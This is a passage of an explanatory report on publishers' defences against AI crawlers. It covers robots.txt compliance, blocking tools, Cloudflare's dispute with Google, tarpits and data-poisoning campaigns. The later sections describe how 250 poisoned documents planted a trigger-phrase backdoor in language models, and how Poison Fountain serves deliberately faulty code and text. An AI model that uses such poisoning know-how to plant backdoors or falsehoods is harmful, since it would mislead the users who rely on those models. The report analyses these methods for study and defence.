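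Anthropic's policy of obeying robots.txt weakens the claim that an assistant cannot work under it. Claude may lose access to some pages that its competitors can read, but so few sites refuse Claude-User that the loss is probably small for now. OpenAI would lose more by obeying, because more sites refuse its fetcher than any other.

OpenAI's documentation is also a poor guide to how ChatGPT-User behaves. TollBit's 42 percent comes from the last quarter of 2025, most of which fell before OpenAI changed the documentation. If TollBit identified fetchers by name alone, some of those requests may have come from impostors. If they were genuine, ChatGPT-User was already reaching refused pages while the documentation implied that it would obey. Yet in July 2026, when OpenAI no longer promised anything, ChatGPT did not fetch Search Engine World's refused page. OpenAI's phrase "may not apply" is consistent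 with both results, so publishers cannot use it to predict what the fetcher will do.

The policy can also hurt a publisher that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. The site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a plain link, but ChatGPT may still read its pages when users ask about them.

### Scrapers without a name

TollBit's counts, like Cloudflare's, miss scrapers that pose as people. Some AI companies hire outside services to fetch pages, and many of these services do not obey robots.txt by default, according to TollBit's (2026) catalogue of them. AI browsers are even harder to recognise. TollBit found that Perplexity's Comet seems to load pages from the user's computer, so the site receives a home IP address and the name of an ordinary Chrome browser.

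Measuring bypasses from access logs makes honest operators look worse than dishonest ones. Google-Agent announces its name, and Google publishes its addresses, which TollBit (2026) says is more identification than most AI companies provide. When Google-Agent fetches a refused page, the log records a bypass, but when a disguised scraper fetches the same page, it is logged as a human reader. If developers moved their fetching from named bots to disguised ones, the measured bypass rate could fall while publishers lost control of more pages. TollBit wants the law to require automated visitors to identify themselves, which would help publishers and also make TollBit's own paywall easier to enforce.

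Planted pages can expose disguised fetchers but are of little use for testing training crawlers. A crawler is unlikely to find a page that nothing links to, and a model trained on the page might never repeat the string planted there. OpenAI says its crawlers stop immediately when robots.txt disallows them. TollBit's 2025 report lists OpenAI among the companies whose bots sometimes bypass refusals, but the OpenAI bots it covers include ChatGPT-User as well as GPTBot. A publisher that wants to know whether GPTBot itself obeys still has to compare the bot's requests for disallowed and open pages in its own log.

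## Blocking crawlers without losing search traffic

A publisher that does not want to rely on voluntary compliance can block a crawler at the network level, so that the server answers the crawler's requests with an error or a test instead of the page. To do this, the server must first recognise the crawler. Google, Microsoft and Apple each use a single crawler for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks one of these crawlers also drops out of that company's search results.

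### How a server recognises a crawler

Many sites block crawlers with a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare that receives each request first and forwards only the ones it accepts. The simplest rule blocks any request with a certain user agent name, such as GPTBot. This doesn't affect human visitors, because ordinary browsers don't use that name. The rule also blocks crawlers that ignore robots.txt, as long as they send their real user agent name, but it doesn't block a scraper that uses Chrome's.

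A site can catch scrapers posing as a known crawler by checking their IP addresses against the ranges the crawler's operator publishes. A site that admits Googlebot needs this check, because otherwise any scraper could get in by using Googlebot's name. Address rules fail against scrapers that rent home internet connections, because their addresses look like those of any household. An owner who responds by blocking whole cloud providers or countries will also shut out people who use a VPN.

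Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers brought to the IETF in 2025, uses cryptographic signatures to help sites recognize the bots they want to admit. The crawler's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The crawler signs parts of each request, including an expiry time, and the server checks the signature against the public key. A scraper without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and the check still works if the operator moves to new IP addresses. But people's browsers don't sign their requests, so a server cannot reject every unsigned request, and the scheme doesn't stop scrapers that don't sign.

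A proxy checks behaviour to find scrapers that pose as people. It may compare the technical details of a connection with those of a real Chrome browser, or detect that a visitor opens 300 pages in a minute and never scrolls. It can then block the visitor or show a CAPTCHA. These methods miss AI browsers that run on a user's own computer and sometimes mistake people for bots, particularly people with unusual browsers or privacy tools.

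Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025, makes each visitor's browser do some computation before it can load a page. The server sends a random string and a short script. The script adds a number to the end of the string, computes a hash (a fixed-length string calculated from the input), and tries new numbers until the hash begins with enough zeros. The server checks the answer with a single computation and gives the browser a cookie so it doesn't have to repeat the work on every page.

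Suppose a site using Anubis requires a hash with four leading zeros. Each digit of the hash has sixteen possible values, so on average one attempt in 65,536 succeeds. A laptop that makes 200,000 attempts a second needs about a third of a second. A scraper that keeps its cookie can load many pages after solving one puzzle. Even if every page required a new puzzle, one processor core making 10 million attempts a second would solve a million of them in under two hours. That much computing will not deter a well-funded AI developer. Anubis mainly stops simple scrapers that download pages without running scripts. It also shuts out people who have turned scripts off, and people with old phones wait longest.

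### How well blocking worked in tests

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured both the use of blocking and its limits. The researchers, mostly from the University of California San Diego, used an automated browser to visit the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024, first under an ordinary Chrome name and then under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. On 1,433 sites, or 14 percent, the page loaded under the Chrome name but not under the Anthropic names. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers excluded another 15 percent of sites that rejected even the Chrome visit, and their method could not detect blocks based on IP addresses.

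Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also refused the same two names in robots.txt, so counting refusals in robots.txt alone misses most of these blocks. In *Say it once*, Cloudflare's announcement of its Bot Preference Sync service, Lee warns that some crawlers treat a mismatch between robots.txt and the firewall as a reason to disregard the site's preferences.

Liu and colleagues then tested Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" option, the only AI-specific blocker any such service offered at the time. They set up their own site behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under the names of AI crawlers and 590 other crawlers, first with the option off and then with it on. The option blocked 17 of the AI crawler names. Cloudflare had not published the list, so its customers could not easily find out that OAI-SearchBot and Applebot still got in. The option also could not stop Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io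 from using pages for training. Because the researchers changed only the name on each request, the test does not show how well Cloudflare catches scrapers that hide their identity.

The researchers could determine whether the option was on for 1,875 popular sites behind Cloudflare, and only 107 (5.7 percent) had turned it on. Cloudflare had not yet begun to block training crawlers by default on new sites.

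The team also tracked which crawlers obeyed robots.txt on two sites of its own for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven complied. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and crawled anyway, and ChatGPT-User made one unexplained visit without reading it. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to fetch a page, both obeyed. Of 23 outside services that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store, one obeyed and 20 never requested the file, so a publisher that wants to keep those 20 out has to block their requests.

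### Artists who want to block and can't

The same study surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earn money from it. More than 79 percent expected AI art to have at least a moderate effect on their job security, and 83 percent had already responded, for example by posting less work or lower-resolution images. More than 97 percent wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75 percent of those artists said they were likely to use it, though 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it.

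Even among the 38 artists who had a personal website and had already heard of robots.txt, 27 had never used it there. The most common reason they gave was that they didn't know how, and nine of the 38 had no control over their file. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, mainly in North America, so the survey probably overstates how worried artists in general are.

A second measurement supports the survey on this point. Of the 1,182 artists' websites Liu and colleagues examined, more than 78 percent ran on one of eight hosting services.

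| Hosting service | What the artist can do about AI crawlers in robots.txt | Artists' sites that refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonmade | Nothing, because the service refuses GPTBot and CCBot for everyone | 100% |
| Squarespace | Press one button | 17% |
| Wix (paid) | Edit the file | 0% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |

Whether an artist's site refused AI crawlers depended almost entirely on what the host had set up, since artists' stated wishes could not have differed this much between hosts. Even Squarespace's button, which promised artists that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models", only changes robots.txt. ArtStation's zero understates its protection, because the service leaves AI crawlers out of robots.txt but presents automated visitors with a test similar to a CAPTCHA.

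### What refusing costs in readers

Liu and colleagues point out that blocking a mixed-use crawler such as Googlebot at the network level blocks it for search as well as AI training. A publisher that wants to stay in search can therefore refuse training only through Google-Extended in robots.txt. Cloudflare argues that publishers' reluctance to block Googlebot gives Google an unfair advantage over AI companies that have no search engine. According to The Next Web (2026), Googlebot gives Google roughly twice as much access to data as rival AI companies have.

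A site that blocks AI crawlers may lose readers even if it still allows Googlebot. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School compared news publishers that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt with publishers that did not. According to Rijo, they estimated that blocking publishers lost roughly 7 percent of weekly traffic within six weeks. The same body of research also includes an estimated loss of 23.1 percent of monthly visits. The two estimates use different periods and measures of traffic, and they differ too much for a publisher to use either as a forecast.

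The cause of the loss is uncertain too. AI services send publishers so few visitors that losing all of them would hardly explain a 7 percent drop. Publishers also choose when to refuse crawlers. One may do so because its traffic is already falling, or may change its paywall in the same month, and a comparison with other publishers cannot fully remove such differences. If the traffic figures include some bots, part of the loss may be crawlers that stopped visiting. And since these publishers used robots.txt, the result does not show how a network-level block would affect traffic.

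### Cloudflare's plan to block Googlebot

When Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers by default in July 2025, it exempted mixed-use crawlers, which collect pages for both search and AI training, because blocking them could have removed its customers from search. Customers could also limit the block to pages with advertisements. Publishers welcomed the move, and in Cloudflare's announcement Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, called it "a game-changer for publishers". But a year later, mixed-use crawlers made up more than 36 percent of the crawler activity that Cloudflare could classify by purpose, according to Weiss and colleagues.

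On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would end the exemption. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, divided AI traffic into search, training and "agent" visits, in which a program acts for a person in real time. From 15 September, new sites would by default allow search but block training and agent visits on pages with advertisements. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner expects a person to see the page.

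Under a second, more drastic change, Cloudflare would judge a crawler with several purposes by the strictest rule that applied to any of them. Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot would be blocked for any customer who had refused training, including those who had switched on the older "Block AI Bots" option when it did not affect search. Those customers could opt out before the deadline. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare also planned to move existing free customers to the new defaults if they had not changed their settings by then.

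Lee and Becker urged companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose, as OpenAI does. If sites had blocked Google's crawler, Google would have lost pages from its index, but the sites would have lost their Google visitors at once.

Cloudflare softened the plan on 21 August. Lee introduced a "Disallow" setting for training, under which a mixed-use crawler could keep its access to a site if its operator met four conditions:

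- The crawler respects a refusal of training in robots.txt.
- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures on how those pages did in search.
- The operator demonstrates publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare also dropped the planned default for most new sites. New customers who say they earn money from pages with advertisements start with "Disallow", and other new customers start with no blocks.

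### The settlement of 15 September

The final version came on the day the blocks were due to start. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes it as "a shared model with Apple, Google, and Microsoft". *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) covers the four settings for AI training that site owners can now choose from.

| Setting | GPTBot and other training-only crawlers | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
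|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a refusal of training in robots.txt |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked on the whole site | Blocked on the whole site |

The second setting admits a mixed-use crawler only if Cloudflare has labeled it "Accountable", meaning that Cloudflare accepts its operator as a trustworthy partner in this arrangement. It blocks all other mixed-use crawlers, along with the training-only ones. Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers all have the label.

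*Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, but Bing did not yet support one in robots.txt. Microsoft aimed to add support in early 2027. Until then, a publisher that chooses Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" setting still needs the older NoArchive or NoCache tags for Bing.

According to Rijo, 17 percent of the sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training, and fewer than 1 percent block search. Cloudflare converted the existing training blocks to the new setting. The percentages help explain why it retreated from its July plan, which would have removed sites that blocked training from Google unless their owners acted in time. Very few of those owners probably wanted that.

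### Who gave way

Cloudflare gave up its main demand, which was that companies use separate crawlers for search and AI. Google, Apple and Microsoft still use one crawler for both. Cloudflare also gave up the automatic block that was supposed to force the change. Customers can still block Googlebot by choosing "Block", but they could always do that with their own firewall rule.

Google and Apple conceded little on training, because both had for years offered the opt-out that the settlement relies on. Microsoft conceded more, because it agreed to read a refusal in robots.txt. Of the conditions, the page-by-page report on training would have helped publishers most. In August, Rijo found that no major operator offered anything like it. Cloudflare gave all three companies its label less than four weeks later. Unless they built such reports in that time, Cloudflare based the label partly on promises.

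The clearest development since then is the four companies' shared training opt-out of 30 October. Cloudflare's pressure may have hastened it, but the IETF began work on a common signal well before this dispute, and Anthropic, which drafted the proposal, has no mixed-use crawler to defend. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an existing rule for all crawlers does not count as a refusal, so publishers have to add the new lines to opt out.

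Publishers cannot tell from their logs whether the settlement has changed what Google trains on, because Googlebot fetches the same pages whether or not a site refuses training. Only Google can see how it uses the pages after fetching them, which is why Cloudflare's condition about page-by-page reports mattered.

### Google's new duties in the United Kingdom

A UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), made more progress with Google on AI summaries. It can set conduct rules for companies it designates as having "strategic market status", and it gave Google that status for general search in October 2025. It proposed a rule about publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed the final version on 3 June.

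Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers make pages available to its search crawler while withholding them from training and from "grounding", in which a model reads a page to answer a question. This applies to AI features in search, such as AI Overviews, and to products outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. Google may not rank a site lower in its ordinary results for using these controls. It must also explain how it uses publishers' pages, give publishers figures on how people interact with their content in AI features, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

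Google resisted parts of this on technical grounds. In February 2026 one of its executives described a separate opt-out from AI Overviews as a major engineering project, according to Rijo. Google also suggested that it could not feasibly separate the model behind its AI search features from the model used in the rest of search. Publishers feared that if they refused grounding, Google could still use their pages to fine-tune the search model (train it further for the task). The CMA extended the final rule to cover fine-tuning.

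By March Google had announced it was developing new controls. On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the rule, it began testing a switch that removes a whole domain from AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. The rule's main obligations were due to become legally binding on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from grounding in search.

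This sequence is better evidence of outside influence than anything in the Cloudflare dispute. Google called the control a major project in February and was testing a version less than four months later, while a regulator was preparing to legally require it. The control appeared four weeks before Cloudflare announced its plan to block Googlebot, so that plan cannot have caused it.

Many publishers wanted separate choices for training, fine-tuning and grounding, and some wanted to appear in AI Overviews while refusing AI Mode. The CMA saw no convincing case for such detailed controls. It also considered making Google separate its crawlers, but chose simpler controls instead. Googlebot therefore still collects the pages, as it does under Cloudflare's settlement. In the UK, however, Google has to file compliance reports and the CMA can demand evidence.

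The rule protects a site's ordinary ranking, but a newspaper that leaves AI Overviews can still lose its place at the top of the page, because Google's summary will link to competitors that stay. Some publishers told the CMA that they might feel they had to stay for this reason. The rule does not set any payment for publishers, although the CMA expects the rule to strengthen their position in negotiations and says that it may propose further measures to ensure a "fair exchange of value".

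### One company's defaults for a fifth of the web

More than a fifth of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so its default settings can affect more sites than most laws on the subject can. Under its July plan, for example, Google could have lost access to every recipe page on a baker's blog if the baker ran advertisements, used Cloudflare's free plan and ignored its emails. The baker would not have made any decision to block Google. Cloudflare changed the plan twice in eleven weeks through blog posts. When Rijo compared the final post with Cloudflare's documentation, the documentation still described the July version.

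Cloudflare also writes statements on its customers' behalf. In July Lee and Becker announced that the company would add a line to the robots.txt files it manages, permitting AI companies to index and excerpt pages but not to reproduce them in full. Many site owners would probably agree with the line, but they had not chosen it. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that Cloudflare's settings for search, agents and training don't let owners set a different policy for each crawler.

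There is still a good argument for letting an intermediary set defaults. The artists' websites show that few people refuse AI crawlers when they have to find the setting themselves, even if they say they want to. A single illustrator also has no bargaining power over Google, whereas Cloudflare could at least get Google, Apple and Microsoft to agree to a common arrangement. Cloudflare's customers can change every default, and the current defaults are mild, since even sites with advertisements stay in search.

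Cloudflare's power to decide which crawlers count as Accountable is harder to justify, because it also sells services to the sites it protects and runs schemes through which AI companies pay for content. Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status across its network as "a deterrent with teeth", but the deterrent is weakest against the largest search companies, because Cloudflare's customers cannot do without them. A new search engine that also trains models with its crawler would be blocked on every site that chose "Disallow AI Training" until Cloudflare gave it the Accountable label. Bingbot received that label months before Microsoft was ready to read sites' refusals of AI training.

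## Trapping crawlers and feeding them junk text

An operator whose scraper gets an error page can tell that the site has recognised it, and may disguise the scraper better next time. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) gives this as a reason to send unwanted scrapers decoy pages instead. A tarpit goes further, answering every request with a generated page whose links lead only to more generated pages.

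### How a tarpit works

The site owner first has to steer scrapers, but not people, into the tarpit. Some owners add a hidden link, which browsers do not display but a program reading the page's HTML will find. Others write a rule in their reverse proxy that sends every request from a suspected bot to the tarpit.

If a scraper follows a hidden link to /maze/a, the tarpit generates a page with a few paragraphs and links to ten more addresses under /maze/. The scraper removes one address from its queue and adds ten. The tarpit creates each page when a scraper requests it, so the site owner doesn't have to store any of them. OSnews explains that Nepenthes, an early and widely reported tarpit, always generates the same page for the same address, which makes the maze look like a set of ordinary files.

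*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how another tarpit, Iocaine, affects a crawler's queue of addresses to visit. The researchers sent a crawler through their own copy of Iocaine and through an ordinary site with similar page sizes and numbers of links. The crawler ran out of pages on the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request added an average of 4.37 new addresses to the queue, and 5,053 were still waiting when the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests. Such a crawl ends only if the crawler's operator has set a limit, such as a maximum number of pages per site.

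### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

In January 2025, a developer who goes by Aaron B released Nepenthes, which makes crawlers wait for each page. *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban* sets the wait at 5 to 30 seconds, which would limit a single connection to about 5,000 pages a day. A large crawler can get around this by opening many connections at once.

Nepenthes can also fill its pages with text from a Markov chain. The program counts which words follow which in a sample text, then picks each next word at random according to those counts. A few words in a row usually read like English, but the sentences mean nothing. One operator used Homer's *Iliad* as the sample, and another used James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

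According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B suggests two uses for Nepenthes. A site owner can hide the addresses of real pages among so many false ones that a crawler is unlikely to find the real ones, or can run the maze purely to waste AI companies' resources. Both also use the owner's computing resources, and PC Gamer repeats the developer's warning of "significant CPU load".

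Nepenthes also traps search crawlers, and Aaron B says Google's was among those in his logs. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025) describes a site that avoids this by disallowing everything in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file get in. A publisher that wants to stay in search results could disallow only the maze, and Googlebot would then skip it and still index the rest of the site.

Iocaine, inspired by Nepenthes, appeared the same month. It sits behind the site's proxy and sends junk to suspected bots while people get the real pages. Its developer designed it to use few resources, and according to the project's description, *iocaine*, serving a junk page takes about the same resources as sending a stored file. The junk is crude; Zhang and colleagues found that it had titles, metadata and links, but no article text.

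Iocaine's false links also help to identify disguised scrapers. Many operators collect addresses with a simple program and later load them in a real browser. No person could have found an address that Iocaine invented for a bot, so a "Chrome user" who requests one is almost certainly part of the same operation. Iocaine can also answer requests for real addresses with junk, so if the owner's rules misclassify Googlebot, Google could index the junk instead of the site's articles.

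Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth in March 2025 as an option for all customers, including those who pay nothing. Only suspected scrapers receive the hidden links to its decoy pages, which a language model writes in advance. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the customer's site, because Cloudflare did not want to add to misinformation online. A visitor that follows the links four pages deep is very probably a program, and Cloudflare uses its details to improve bot detection for other customers. The product's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, says that the links do not affect search rankings and that bots which respect no-crawl instructions ignore them. Cloudflare concedes that scrapers have learned to look for hidden links, which makes simple traps of this kind less effective.

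| Tool | Main aim | Cost to the site owner | Risk to search listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Waste crawlers' time | Processor time on the owner's server | High if search crawlers can enter the maze |
| Iocaine | Keep scrapers off the real pages | Low, according to its developer | Depends on the owner's rules for search crawlers |
| AI Labyrinth | Identify bots | None for existing Cloudflare customers | None, according to Cloudflare |

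### A billion requests to an invented company

*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), presented at an IETF meeting in Vienna in July 2026, describes a website that Silvers, an engineer, built for a company that does not exist. The site had a valid robots.txt file and tens of billions of possible pages, and Silvers did nothing to slow or block crawlers. In five months it served a billion requests for 969 million different addresses.

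| Bot | Requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 247.6 million | 91 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| SemrushBot (marketing data) | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |
| Applebot | 29.7 million | 15,069 |
| Googlebot (mobile) | 5.5 million | 1 |

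Silvers says the five busiest bots made more than 75 percent of requests, but his figures for them add up to about 60 percent. The top row, Alibaba's Qwen, is also less certain than the others, because the requests he attributes to it were labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser by way of a Google search. If he identified them by network address, some may have come from other customers of Alibaba's cloud service.

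GPTBot requested robots.txt only five times, but this does not show that it broke any rule, because Silvers had invited crawlers in. Some companies also seem to read the file under one name and crawl under another. OpenAI's search crawler requested robots.txt 194,888 times, and a second Meta bot 104,157 times.

In the one log line that Silvers showed, the server sent 23,392 bytes. If every page were that size, a billion pages would total about 23 terabytes, which is a rough estimate of the data served. That page may not have been typical, but its size is compatible with Silvers's peak figures. At 1,500 requests and 1.5 gigabits per second, pages averaged about 125 kilobytes before compression, and compression could plausibly shrink generated text to a fifth of its size, or about 25 kilobytes.

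None of this shows that any of the text was used to train a model. Silvers could count what his server sent, but each company decides afterwards which pages to keep for training.

### Whether tarpits lighten the load on a site

People who promote tarpits often claim that tarpits reduce the load on the real site, raise AI developers' costs and make their models worse. The evidence differs for each claim.

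The evidence that these tools reduce server load is mainly what their developers say. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Iocaine's developer says crawlers had been using nearly all his bandwidth, which indicates how much he could save. The project's description promises a significant reduction in load but gives no before-and-after figures.

A tarpit could reduce the load on a site's server if junk text takes less computing to produce than the real pages, as it might for a code host that runs a database query for each page. But the scraper may also send more requests, because it keeps finding new links. Silvers's server took about 10 milliseconds to produce each page and hosted no real site, yet requests from Qwen still overwhelmed it. Many of his subdomains received around 10 million requests each, and he suspects that bots treat every subdomain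 as a separate website with its own speed limit.

Some operators therefore use the maze only to identify visitors to block. The operator who set waits of 5 to 30 seconds in Nepenthes also blocks any address that keeps coming back. Blocking saves the site the work of serving that visitor, at least until it returns from a new address.

### What a trapped crawler costs its operator

Tarpits catch large AI developers' crawlers. 404 Media describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's training crawler visited a maze of billions of linked one-page sites more than 3 million times in a day. Someone claiming to run an AI company wrote on Hacker News that tarpits are easy to avoid, and Aaron B replied that he had several million lines of logs as evidence to the contrary.

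But being trapped costs a crawler's operator little money. At 23,392 bytes a page, GPTBot took about 3.5 terabytes from Silvers's site in five months. Cloud storage commonly costs around two cents per gigabyte a month, so OpenAI could have kept every page for about $70 a month. The crawler also used machine time and network capacity, but Silvers's site was a small part of AI crawlers' activity. Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers on its network in March 2025. At that rate, the billion requests to Silvers's site equal about half an hour of crawling.

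Thousands of busy tarpits would cost developers more. Ars Technica found it hard to tell how many sites run Nepenthes, partly because owners have a reason not to disclose it. A developer could limit how many pages its crawler takes from each domain, including subdomains. That would save money, but the crawler might miss pages on very large real sites.

### Why 250 documents can matter and a million junk pages may not

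The strongest evidence that a little bad text can harm a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

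Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. In this study, the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents still caused the fault, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of those models' training data.

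Feeding a model 250 pages from a tarpit would not necessarily do similar damage. The researchers designed every poisoned document to teach the same specific association, whereas pages of Markov-chain text have no such association in common. The fault was also narrow, since the models wrote normally whenever the phrase was absent. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different fault. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

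Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, studied something closer to junk text. They trained small models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on text mixed with random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). When 20 percent of the training data was random, the models' error in predicting clean text rose by only about 1 percent. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was about 71 percent with or without the noise. They think this is because random text contains almost no pattern to learn and looks so unlike real writing that whatever a model does learn from it has little effect elsewhere.

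Noise drawn from a narrow part of the vocabulary did more harm, lowering accuracy by about 1.4 points in one version of the test, so the type of junk matters. The experiment did not include Markov-chain text, which is closer to real language than random tokens are. But tarpits would have to supply an enormous amount of text to make up 20 percent of a modern training set.

Before training, developers also discard most of what they crawl. Their filters remove pages that are in the wrong language, don't look like prose or are scored as low quality by a classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran pages from Iocaine and Nepenthes through three public sets of filters, and between 0 and 6.7 percent passed. The filters weren't detecting junk specifically, because they also removed most ordinary pages. The filters used for FineWeb, a public training dataset, passed 5.6 to 6.7 percent of Nepenthes pages and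 only 8.7 percent of ordinary crawled pages, partly because most of the ordinary pages weren't in English. The same filters passed 69 percent of the archived pages from a blogger's home-made tarpit.

Deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies, works well against tarpits that reuse their text. Common Crawl had archived the blogger's tarpit 179 times, but those captures held only 55 distinct documents. Nepenthes writes new text for each address, so 511 captures of its pages held 495 distinct documents.

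Some junk does get through the filters. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from the Nepenthes developer's own maze, which the filters had classed as English with 98.5 percent confidence. Any model trained on that part of FineWeb is trained on the page, but one page of nonsense in 443 million will not noticeably change a model.

### Poison Fountain

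False statements in good English are harder to remove from training data than nonsense. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Later training on sample conversations reduced the influence of such claims, more so in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

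Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, supplies text and computer code with deliberate errors. Website owners who take part forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates a new response each time. A separate program, *Miasma*, puts the same material into a tarpit. An employee of a major US technology company, who asked to remain anonymous, told the press about the campaign, according to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The source said that the 250-document study had inspired the campaign. According to Futurism, the organisers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

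Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one false fact, misused programming function or logical error in 68 percent of those, and no errors in the rest, though all were meant as poison. They then ran the responses through public filters.

| Material | Share that passed the filters |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code | 93.6% |
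| Ordinary code from GitHub | 95.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the filters |

The figure for code is the campaign's best result, because it shows that these filters check whether code is well formed but not whether it works. However, the filters were built for code from public repositories such as GitHub, while Poison Fountain sends its code to web crawlers, so somebody would have to upload the code to a repository before it could enter such a dataset.

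The campaign's measured reach is small. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own address. The researchers found one independent site that served the material, and Common Crawl had no record of it. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so the true total may be much higher.

The 250-document result would not apply even if the total were higher, because Poison Fountain's errors vary from one response to the next, whereas the study used documents that all trained the model toward the same fault. A large enough volume of faulty code might still make a model worse at programming, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material to test this. No one has yet measured damage to any model from the campaign.

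### Poisoning as protest

Campaigners have had more visible success with AI search answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group called r/poison had gained 46,000 followers since January, and that coordinated posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini app repeated it within 24 hours.

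Despite that title, the hot-dog story almost certainly did not enter the model through training, which takes far longer than a day. An assistant that searches the web can repeat a false claim as soon as it finds the page, and will stop if the page disappears or drops in the search rankings. The underlying model does not change. Such a false answer shows a weakness in how assistants choose sources, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model.

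TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the harm also falls on the wrong people. Someone who asks about the president's health, or copies faulty code from an assistant, had no part in scraping websites. In *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish digital humanities blog, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that manipulating AI systems counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

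Many participants may not care whether these tactics work. "Let's fight back, even if it's not successful," Aaron B told Ars Technica. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, of which 4.6 percent concerned data poisoning, far fewer than concerned altering images to mislead models. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts on the project's forum.

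A tarpit that robots.txt puts off limits gives AI developers a reason to obey the file, because crawlers that obey it never enter the tarpit. But the penalty for disobeying is probably too small to change a large developer's behaviour. Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage AI systems whether or not crawlers follow publishers' rules, so joining the campaign gives a publisher nothing to negotiate with.

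## Altering images so that models learn them wrongly

An illustrator whose portfolio is on someone else's platform often cannot edit robots.txt or block a crawler, but can change a picture before uploading it. A University of Chicago group that includes Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng offers two free programs for this. Both add a perturbation, a change that people hardly notice but misleads a model trained on the picture. The group released Glaze in March 2023 to stop others from imitating a particular artist's style. In January 2024 it released Nightshade, which targets what a model learns about ordinary words such as "dog".

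### How an image model picks up a style

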